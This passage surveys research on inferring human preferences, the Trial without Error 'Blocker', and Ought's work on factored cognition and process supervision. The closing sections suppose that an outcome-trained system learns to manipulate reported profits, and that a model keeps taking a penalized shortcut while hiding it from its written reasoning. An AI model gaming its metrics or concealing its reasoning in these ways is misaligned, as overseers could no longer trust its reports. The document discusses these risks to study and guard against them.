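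The data covered 25 drivers, more than 100,000 miles of driving and a map of over 300,000 road segments, about 2,000 times the number of squares in the maze from Baker's experiments. On trips that the program hadn't seen, the route it predicted as most likely shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Softmax choice at each corner matched 77%, and predicting the fastest route matched 72%, so much of the accuracy came from the map and the speed of the roads. The model assumes that all 25 drivers have the same tastes and know the city, which is reasonable for professionals on familiar streets. The approach has since been used on a much larger scale in Google Maps, where Rawat and Rust report that the IRL system improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

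*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the assumption about what the person is trying to do. It models a human and a robot playing a game in which both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what that reward is, so the human has a reason to teach the robot.

In one of their examples, she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes she chose as an expert working alone would, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that she values both kinds about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. An apparent mistake may therefore be deliberate teaching,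 a possibility that the models of Alice and Beth left out.

The human in this game knows her own reward exactly and plans perfectly, so she is less realistic than Alice. The method also had little advantage in scale at first, because the computation grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed an exponential factor from this computation, which then let them relax the assumption that the human is rational.

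Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked much less of people. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. One neural network learns a reward function from these answers while another learns to act in ways that earn the reward. The link between reward and answer is

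P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the first network assigns to the clips. This is softmax choice between two options, and Christiano and colleagues trace it to a choice rule that came from psychology. They added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Without it, a clip that is better by 10 would lose a comparison only once in about 22,000 times, so a single careless click could pull the reward function a long way. With it, the worse clip always has at least a 5% chance of winning.

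Christiano and colleagues found that between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks they tried, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method needs no theory of how people plan, because the person only has to judge. Someone who can't control a robot's joints can still recognize a good backflip. Temptation also hardly matters within a two-second clip. Christiano and colleagues considered discounting but left it out of the formula, remarking in a footnote that inferring a person's discount function would also be reasonable.

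| Method | What it assumes about the person | What it was tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Knows the roads and chooses better routes more often | 100,000 miles of taxi trips |
| Cooperative IRL | Knows her own reward, plans perfectly and may teach | Small simulated games |
| Learning from comparisons | Judges short clips correctly, apart from random errors | Atari games and simulated robots |
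| Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's model | May be misinformed or impatient, and may or may not foresee her own lapses | Up to three walks on a small grid |

None of the three machine learning methods could represent a predictable mistake, so in that sense the group supplied something new, but it stayed rare. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate observe that the real relationship between preferences and behavior is much more complex than any of the models in common use. Machine learning researchers knew that people make mistakes, but they had a practical reason to keep their models simple. Even five unknown quantities with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, each describing a possible person, and the observer in Evans's models has to solve a planning problem for each one. The taxi model needed only 22 weights, which the program could improve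 a little at a time.

Researchers might also have used machine learning to discover people's errors from data, without help from psychologists. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) by training a neural network to imitate the way a person turns a reward into a plan. The learned planner could lead to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the person's bias. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and replacing an exact planner with it lost far more accuracy than the flexibility gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. This conclusion supports the group's approach fairly directly, but it is a judgment only about the neural networks of 2019.

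### Telling a mistake from a preference

Christiano had already questioned the fourth premise in a blog post on what he called the easy goal inference problem. To remove practical obstacles, he imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought even this problem was still far from solved.

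If the table belongs to a weak chess player, a program that copies it predicts her every move and loses as often as she does. To play better than she does, the program has to identify her mistakes, which the table doesn't mark. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of the player would only imitate her. Any improvement on the person has to come from the error model, which Christiano called "the main affair." He doubted that describing how people fall short of rationality would be easier than describing all of their behavior. He thought progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but was more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

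His post also contains the best reply. In a narrow domain such as chess or driving across town, everyone knows roughly what the person wants, and a simple error model is about right. A system could correct a few well-understood errors, such as walking to a closed shop, and leave the rest of the person's behavior alone. That would help many people without solving the general problem. This approach offers little guidance for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about which decisions were mistakes.

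Evans himself wrote a post with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, on what goes wrong in IRL when the model of the person is slightly off. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal but mispredicts two of her days off is right only 98% of the time, so a program that selects models by accuracy will choose the wrong one. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the program will predict that she ignores it.

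Steinhardt and Evans accept the objection that real behavior contains more detail, and that someone who studies for an exam does so differently from someone who reads textbooks for fun. But they point to a discouraging precedent. Linguistic theory represents sentences as trees, yet language models that ignored the trees predicted the next word better than models that used them. This shows that a truer model can predict less accurately, though not that it usually does. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the person's reward, which in this case would mean day 100.

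Their list of possible misunderstandings includes much more than biases. If Ana takes the stairs because the elevator is broken, an observer that doesn't know this may conclude that she likes stairs. A person who keeps forgetting a password could look like someone who wants to reset it. Data can mislead too, since internet companies hold many short records of many people, and long-term plans show up only in long records of the same person.

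Even perfect prediction of behavior would not be enough to identify what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that works for everyone became available. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may think he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts what he would do in a wide range of imagined situations, so observing him in more of them can't refute it. People reject the theory because of what they know about addiction. One approach Steinhardt and Evans mention is to predict what a person would choose after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. That might well help with Bob, unless he stayed in denial even after reflecting.

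Mindermann and Armstrong, who both did this work while connected with FHI and thanked Evans in their paper, turned the problem into mathematics. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into behavior. The observer knows the behavior completely and wants to recover the pair. Suppose that Ana chooses coffee over tea every morning. At least three pairs fit:

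| Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks what she wants most |
| −1 | 0 | Picks what she wants least |
| 0 | 0 | Picks coffee, whatever she wants |

Every possible reward fits some planner. This is worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell described, because watching Ana in more situations doesn't help. A robot that acted on the second row would bring her tea every day.

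Preferring the simplest explanation gives an observer little reason to reject the second row, even though it seems absurd. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Turning the first row into the second takes little more than two minus signs, so their programs have nearly the same length. The same holds for a realistic description of a person and its opposite. They also argue that the realistic description will be longer than crude ones like those in the table, because it has to include a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong prove the result about opposites for any reasonable programming language, but the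 claim that the realistic description is longer is a conjecture, which they support with arguments.

Yet people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone could not supply. A few such assumptions might be enough for an observer to learn the rest from data. Evans and Stuhlmüller's programs already contained some. For example, they excluded the possibility that a walker heads for the place she likes least. The theorem therefore does not refute their conclusions about Alice, but it does mean that those conclusions rested partly on the programmers' assumptions.

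If the observer knows the bias, a mistake can even help the observer infer what a person wants. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a person who can reach either of two prizes only by passing near a hole. A rational person stays away whichever prize she prefers, so her behavior doesn't show which one that is. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better.

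### When the observer knows the bias

Even a correct account of a person's biases is not, in general, enough to determine her preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Their proof gives the observer unlimited data and complete knowledge of how the person discounts, including whether she is naive or sophisticated. For earlier IRL work on hyperbolic discounting, they cite three papers, beginning with the one by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman.

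They use the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit, one step later, has a reward of 30. Clara, a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, joins because the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, when she signs up. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so she goes home. Dana discounts in the same way, but she likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing out of it afterward.

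| | Clara | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward one step later | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, at the front desk | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |

Going home is worth 0 to both Clara and Dana at either point, so under softmax choice they behave identically, however often the observer watches. Without discounting, Clara would gain 14 by exercising and Dana would lose 1. An assistant meant to help a member overcome temptation can't infer from her behavior whether she is tempted. Skalse and Abate show that nearly every environment allows pairs like this one.

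However, the proof concerns one environment at a time, and the two women can behave differently when circumstances change. If the gym delivered the benefit immediately, Clara would start exercising and Dana still wouldn't. Observers see real people in many situations, but rarely in the most informative ones.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied people who misjudge their own experiences. Suppose a diner remembers every good meal correctly but remembers 40% of bad meals as good. At a restaurant where half the meals are good, she will think that 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 70%, of them were. A diner with an accurate memory at a restaurant where 70% of the meals are good has the same impressions and therefore makes the same choices. They prove that an observer who sees only the choices can never do better than guessing at telling the two diners apart. The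 proof depends on the observer not seeing the meals, so an app with reliable information about the restaurant's quality might be able to distinguish them.

A diner with confirmation bias explains away a bad meal more readily the more she expects a good one. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect this bias by making the favored option fail many times in a row, after which an unbiased person gives up and a biased one stays. With enough failures, the test can be as reliable as the observer likes, provided the person started out confident enough. But an assistant running the test would have to serve its user badly on purpose. The test can also fail for the diner whose errors don't depend on her expectations. Nobody has yet established whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

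Other recent work finds similar limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. In general, an observer can infer only which action such a person prefers most in each situation. If Ana settles on coffee, the observer knows that she likes coffee best but not whether she prefers tea to water. Learning more requires an assumption about how people choose, such as softmax choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behavior also only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about how the world works. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the observer's model of choice is wrong, the calculation still produces a definite reward, which may not be the person's own.

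Economists had encountered much of this earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the basic result, that softmax behavior alone doesn't determine the reward, to econometric papers from 1994 and 2002. Both fields address this by fixing part of the reward in advance. An economist hired by an AI lab could therefore have brought many of the same ideas as the group from MIT and Stanford.

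The proofs rule out a complete correction for human error but not partial ones, which machine learning researchers have started to try. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that training on human feedback assumes people judge rationally and in line with their long-term goals, and describes earlier work that infers a person's mistaken beliefs along with the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the parameter that these cognitive science chapters call α, so that the learner trusts some of a person's answers less than others. This accounts for an answer's unreliability, which is easier than working out what the person would have said without the bias.

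### Copying a person's judgment

During these arguments, Evans and Stuhlmüller also worked on a project that did not model human reasoning. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked how a machine could learn by trial and error without ever making a disastrous error. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the project, as it had Evans and Stuhlmüller's work on preferences.

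A person watches a program learn to play an Atari game. Whenever the program is about to do something catastrophic, the person blocks the action, substitutes a safe one and gives the program a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker trains on the record of the person's decisions. It then takes over the blocking, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker contains no beliefs, goals or α, and only takes an image of the game and a proposed action and outputs whether to block.

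Atari games have no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined some: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. An overseer can prevent each of these at the last moment, without planning ahead or even being good at the game. Programs without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the programs still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001.

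Programs that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were never blocked, kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. The Pong program attempted about 0.012 per game even after it had mastered Pong. When the researchers removed the randomness from its choices, the rate rose to 0.079, but when they also stopped it from learning, the rate fell to zero. This suggests that continued training was making the network forget how bad the catastrophes were. The Pong Blocker did not have this problem, and it worked equally well on other programs, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

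The Road Runner experiment showed how imitation can fail. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and score more points there than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote, in a position unlike the examples the Blocker had learned from. The researchers then looked through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled ones and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. They treated the overseer's errors as bad labels, whereas the approach in Evans and Stuhlmüller's earlier papers would have been to try to explain why the overseer made them.

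The Blocker also avoids Christiano's objection, since a safety check only has to be as good as the person it copies. Its main weakness is the cost of the person's time, which Saunders and colleagues calculate as

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The figure is low because an untrained program attempts catastrophes often. A program that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt one only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges, they estimated at least a year.

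Human attention is still a bottleneck in robotics. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes robot-learning systems in which an operator generally has to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the right movement. Its own system gives these jobs to a second program that learns alongside the robot, with a person ready to step in if both fail.

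## Deliberation and reasoning in small steps at Ought

The Blocker could learn from a person because each of that person's decisions took about a second. Many decisions that people want help with take hours, and people's first reactions are often wrong. By 2017, when Evans gave a workshop talk called *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment*, he and Stuhlmüller were looking for ways to obtain the judgments people would reach after careful thought, instead of inferring their preferences from their behavior.

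### What people would say on reflection

A deliberative judgment is the answer a person gives after taking time to reason, look things up, run experiments or consult others. In his slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans calls this a "slow judgment." A student may click on a video lecture within seconds and like it within a minute, but only someone who has tracked down the lecturer's sources can say whether it is accurate.

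In the models of Alice's walk, each bias needed its own formula, and any bias the programmer left out could distort the estimate of her tastes. A system that predicts deliberative judgments needs no formula for temptation, because it only has to predict which route Alice would say an assistant should suggest if she thought carefully about it, and she would allow for her weakness for donuts herself. Evans describes an agent that takes the action a person would most approve of after slow judgment.

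In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues connect this idea with AI safety. One could build a machine that makes every decision as a human would, rather than one that shares human goals. They think this is promising only if the machine imitates people's careful decisions, and they cite the two earlier papers on biased planners in support. A machine that made thousands of careful judgments per second might be far more capable than any person, while people could still follow its reasoning.

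This works only if careful thought removes errors, and some people use extra time to find better excuses. Someone also has to decide how long Alice should think, what she may read and whom she may consult. The approach therefore still needs normative assumptions of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong identified, but now they are about what counts as careful thought.

### Guessing the slow answer from quick ones

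Slow judgments are hard to collect in large numbers. If finding the errors in a lecture takes five hours, checking a million lectures takes five million hours. Evans and his colleagues hoped to use a few slow judgments and many quick ones, since a person's guess after 30 seconds is some evidence of what she will say later.

They designed two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, named for a style of rough estimation, volunteers gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example, that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Volunteers weren't allowed to look anything up. In the Politifact task, they gave the probability that a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and they could search the web. Professional fact-checkers' verdicts were used as the correct answers.

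Each volunteer answered every question three times. For a Fermi comparison, the volunteer had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. For Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements.

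The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow judgment on a particular question. Evans and colleagues scored them by mean squared error, the average of

(predicted probability − the person's slow judgment)²

They also repeated the test after hiding 97% of the slow judgments in the training data, to simulate a project that could collect very few. Several of the algorithms used collaborative filtering, a technique used to predict one person's film ratings from other people's.

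| Method | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% of them | Politifact, all slow judgments | Politifact, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Bayesian regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering by matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering by nearest neighbors | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
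| Collaborative filtering by neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |

Taking square roots gives the rough size of a typical error. Always predicting 50% was off by about 37 percentage points. The best method did slightly better, with errors of 31 points on Fermi comparisons and 35 on Politifact. It ignored both the wording of the question and the identity of the person, so it had learned nothing about how any individual thinks.

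On Fermi comparisons, the volunteers' quick and slow answers were so similar that quick answers were bound to be a good substitute. This makes it less encouraging that the algorithms lost only about a third of their best advantage over predicting 50% when nearly all the slow judgments were hidden.

Evans and his colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. A few extra minutes had changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped. Half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, which made it hard to separate real differences between people from noise. The best two-thirds of volunteers may not have differed in skill. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn to tell a hard question from an easy one by its wording. The researchers had tried paying workers on Mechanical Turk in a pilot study, but struggled to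 find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without rewarding people for looking up the answers.

They suggested that future projects could record the individual steps people take while deliberating. Ought had already begun to build tools for that.

### A person with a hundred copies

Ought's main project was factored cognition, which means splitting hard reasoning tasks into small parts. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. If every copy can also delegate to 100 copies of its own, there are 10,101 workers, who together do about 2,500 hours of work, more than a full-time year, while only 15 minutes pass for you.

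The idea comes from Paul Christiano, whose plan for AI safety alternates between two steps. Amplification gives a person, or a machine that imitates one, many assistants. Distillation then trains a fast machine to give the answers the whole group would have given. Copies of this machine become the assistants in the next round, so nobody has to run the full tree of assistants, which would soon become impossibly large. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the first distillation step as similar to the prediction problem Evans and his colleagues attempted.

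In Ought's version, each person works in a separate workspace that shows one question. The person can make notes, ask sub-questions or reply, and someone else answers each sub-question without seeing the original. One of the harder Fermi comparisons asked whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. Few people could say in 15 seconds, but the question splits easily:

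```
Is the product less than 328 million?  Yes
├─ What do $600 in quarters weigh, in pounds?  About 30
│  ├─ How many quarters make $600?  2,400
│  ├─ How much does a quarter weigh?  About 5.7 grams
│  └─ What is 2,400 × 5.7 grams, in pounds?  About 30
├─ What is the area of Canada, in square miles?  About 3.9 million
└─ What is 30 × 3.9 million?  117 million
```

The person who knows the weight of a quarter doesn't need to know anything about Canada. All information passed between people is recorded, so a reader can check any step. A machine can also learn more easily from thousands of short steps than from an answer given after a long period of unrecorded thought.

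The isolation also makes mistakes harder to catch. If someone answers 57 grams by mistake, the coins come to about 300 pounds, the product exceeds a billion, and the final answer is wrong. A person doing the whole sum might notice that 300 pounds is too heavy for a bag of coins, but the person at the top sees only a number. If careful, that person would ask for a second estimate using a different method, such as finding how many quarters weigh a pound, which adds questions to the tree.

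### Programmers in relay

In July 2018, Ought reported that it had run only informal experiments, with one user at a time. Stuhlmüller said elsewhere that the early participants knew the research background and that Ought planned to move on to contractors.

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a larger experiment with help from Evans and Ought. Programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematics and code. After ten minutes, each player handed over the notes and the program to someone who had not seen the earlier work. As Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

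The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The relay was therefore probably less efficient, but many chains were short and nobody ran a proper comparison. One problem passed through 41 people without being solved, probably because of a single wrong line of code that no one could find in ten minutes. A participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. The best turns began with a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

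Goldhaber and Evans didn't conclude much about factored cognition from this, because the players were inexperienced and the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have been the obstacle. It is still useful evidence of how much work it takes to hand a problem over.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's most careful experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested whether people could evaluate an argument that none of them had seen in full. The arguments were about movie reviews by Roger Ebert. An employee read a review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The employee then argued for the claim, true or not, using smaller claims and quotes from the review. A second person picked quotes that undermined the argument.

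Each judge saw one step of an argument. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and rated how likely the main claim would be if the smaller ones were true. Others saw one of the smaller claims with its quotes. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments and simpler versions of each.

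| What the judges had to go on | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotes | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotes | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the full arguments helped. But the four-point gain from adding smaller claims comes from about two arguments, and Ought doesn't treat it as a real difference. The accuracies are also inflated, because the researchers waited until they had seen the data to choose how to combine the judges' ratings and how high a rating a step needed. With other reasonable settings, accuracy on the full arguments dropped to 59% or 55%. Judges also gave widely different ratings to the same step.

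The method is strict because every step must pass. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a true claim with four steps passes 66% of the time, and one with 20 steps only 12%. Ought hoped to extend the method to deeper trees and whole collections of books, which would require much more reliable judges or a less strict rule.

Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under one setting and found that in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. In one of these, the smaller claims showed that the reviewer was glad a film was reaching audiences despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement was spreading, which the review didn't support. The opponent couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotes, and a quote can't show that evidence is missing. Letting opponents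 write a sentence of their own would probably have fixed this.

Other problems came from splitting up the text. One review called the activists in a film "rich kids" and "brats," so they sounded like high-school students to anyone who saw only those words. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review. The experiment was also easier than real use would be, because the same employees wrote both the claims and the arguments and knew the experiment's purpose.

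### Can all reasoning be split up?

A math textbook illustrates the difficulty. A student who reaches a problem in chapter ten has spent weeks on the earlier chapters and developed a feel for what tends to work. A hundred strangers who each get 15 minutes with the same problem lack that feel, and the student couldn't write it down for them. People also sometimes give up on a puzzle and find the answer in the shower the next morning, without knowing which steps led to it.

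Defenders of factored cognition reply that a tree of short questions can in principle carry out any computation, since people can carry out a program one line at a time. A student's weeks of study are also a series of short moments, each building on what she remembers from earlier ones. If a tree can store that knowledge and look it up when needed, it could do what she does. The people answering the questions could begin by working through chapter one of the textbook and writing down what they learn.

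This reply shows that a suitable tree may exist, but not that people could find it. Someone who can ride a bicycle can't necessarily write instructions that would teach a stranger to ride. Ought's movie experiment ran into a mild version of this problem. One review praised a film by describing several scenes, and no single sentence showed that the critic liked it. A larger tree might have captured the effect, but the experiment didn't try one. For now, whether people can find a suitable tree seems to depend on the task, and arithmetic is much easier to split up than literary tone.

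### Language models take over the steps

All of these experiments used people, who are slow and expensive. Once language models could answer simple questions, a program could send the sub-questions to a model instead. EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, tried this with GPT-3, which was bad at even simple arithmetic. Splitting the calculations into steps greatly improved its results.

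Ought applied the idea of reasoning in small steps to scientific papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which a programmer writes a simple chain of questions, runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, looks for the step that failed and improves it. The team also built a tool called ICE that displays every call to the language model, so the programmer can see whether, for example, the program picked the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

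In one case, the program had to decide whether a medical trial used a placebo. The existing method picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and asked a model to answer from it. It often chose badly, so Reppert and his colleagues wrote two new sets of sub-questions. One followed their own reasoning as readers, listing the groups in the trial, describing what each received and asking whether any of the treatments looked like a placebo. The other asked the same simple question of every paragraph and combined the answers. For a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, one paragraph showed that there was a placebo, because it described an identical bottle containing the liquid used to deliver the drug.

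For harder questions, they found a clever way to pick out useful paragraphs. The program shows the model a paragraph and measures how readily it would reply, "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt." The score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where each p is the probability the model gives to the next piece of that sentence, and t is the number of pieces. A low score suggests that the paragraph does contain an answer. On questions about whether patients had kept to their treatment, this raised the share of relevant paragraphs that the program found from 9% to 76%. Adding a few examples of expert answers then showed the model how much detail to give.

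| Task | Earlier method | Best new program | Number of test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Which groups were in each trial? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| Did patients keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

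Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. A short list of keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task, but only 10% on the second. For 79 of the 135 treatment groups, the paper gave no information about whether patients kept to the treatment, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, more than the earlier method. The last row is better evidence, because Reppert and his colleagues developed the program for medical trials and it still worked in another field.

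Nearly all the improvement on the first task came from asking about every paragraph. The questions modeled on the researchers' reasoning added almost nothing, because the model kept giving reasons why patients might have known which treatment they were getting. Splitting the task helped mainly because the model could read only about 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, which was too few for a long paper. Later models can read far more at once, which weakens this reason for splitting, but the wish to check the steps is still a reason to do it.

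Language models also have trouble combining the answers to sub-questions. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Ofir Press and others, who found that when a model answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

### Judging the process or the outcome

By 2022 Ought had a broader argument for working this way. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) contrast two kinds of machine learning system. An outcome-based system learns as a whole, from whether its final results are good. A process-based system consists of understandable steps that people supervise directly. Most real systems fall somewhere in between.

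Their more practical reason for preferring process is that many important questions have no outcome to learn from. A forecaster who wants to know the effects of a vaccine in 30 years can't wait for millions of results. In a talk, Stuhlmüller gave the example of someone deciding whether to have a medical procedure. Engineers had not watched earlier copies of the James Webb Space Telescope succeed or fail, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them. A person wondering whether to take iron supplements can search for studies, discard any that are badly designed or cover the wrong kind of patient, and summarize the rest. If each step is sound, she has some reason to trust the conclusion.

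The other reason is safety. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system trained on outcomes will find ways to make its results look better than they are. For example, a business adviser rewarded for reported profits might learn to manipulate the reports. Such a strategy would have less room to develop if people understood what each part of the system did and had chosen it for that job.

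Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training the whole system on results almost always improves whatever single metric is used. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training overtook the carefully structured systems that came first. They hope that an advanced process-based system could resist this pressure by rejecting any change that would blur the roles of its parts. This seems optimistic, since the system's owner could remove that safeguard to get better results. Their stronger point is that process-based methods have to be ready before people need them, because nobody will switch to a safer system that barely works.

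The case studies don't test the safety argument, because Reppert and his colleagues always had the correct answers and used them to find and repair bad steps. In the situations that worry Stuhlmüller and Byun, nobody knows the correct answer, so the supervisor has to recognize a bad step by examining the step itself.

### From experiments to Elicit

The placebo questions came from Elicit, the research assistant Ought was building at the time. In December 2020, less than a year after the movie experiment, Byun had invited people to test an assistant based on GPT-3. By early 2023, Elicit could answer about 20 standard questions about a paper, as well as questions users wrote themselves.

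Literature review suited Ought's ideas because it is a long task that divides naturally into searching, screening and summarizing, and because a user can check an extracted answer against the passage it came from. It also gave Ought a steady supply of real questions from people who cared about the answers, which the earlier experiments had lacked.

Elicit is still operating as a separate company in 2026, which shows demand for help with evidence. Its survival is less informative about process supervision, because customers who get accurate summaries have little reason to care how the system produced them.

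### Written reasoning and separate steps

Later experiments have supported parts of Ought's case. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compares rewarding a model for each correct step of a math solution with rewarding it for the final answer. Rewarding steps led to significantly better performance, even when OpenAI judged the models by their final answers. Supervising steps therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, at least in subjects where people can tell whether a step is right. In an earlier comparison, described by Reppert and colleagues, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct but needed more human labeling.

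*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* addresses a different problem, which is that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. The researchers found that the written reasoning reflected the actual reasoning more faithfully when models broke a question into sub-questions and answered those.

Faithfulness matters to anyone who rewards or penalizes what a model writes. If a developer penalized a model for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning, the model could stop mentioning the shortcut and still take it, because its answer doesn't have to depend on that reasoning.

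In Ought's preferred design, one call to a model produces a step and a separate call uses it. If the second call receives only that step and could not solve the problem without it, the step must have contributed to the answer. Reppert and colleagues note that ordinary written reasoning does not guarantee this.

Suppose a program decides whether a drug works by having one call extract a trial's results and another assess them. If the first call omits the number of patients who dropped out, the second can't use it. A supervisor can find the omission by comparing the extract with the paper. But if both calls can read the whole paper, the second may ignore the extract, so a supervisor learns little about the final answer by checking the extract.

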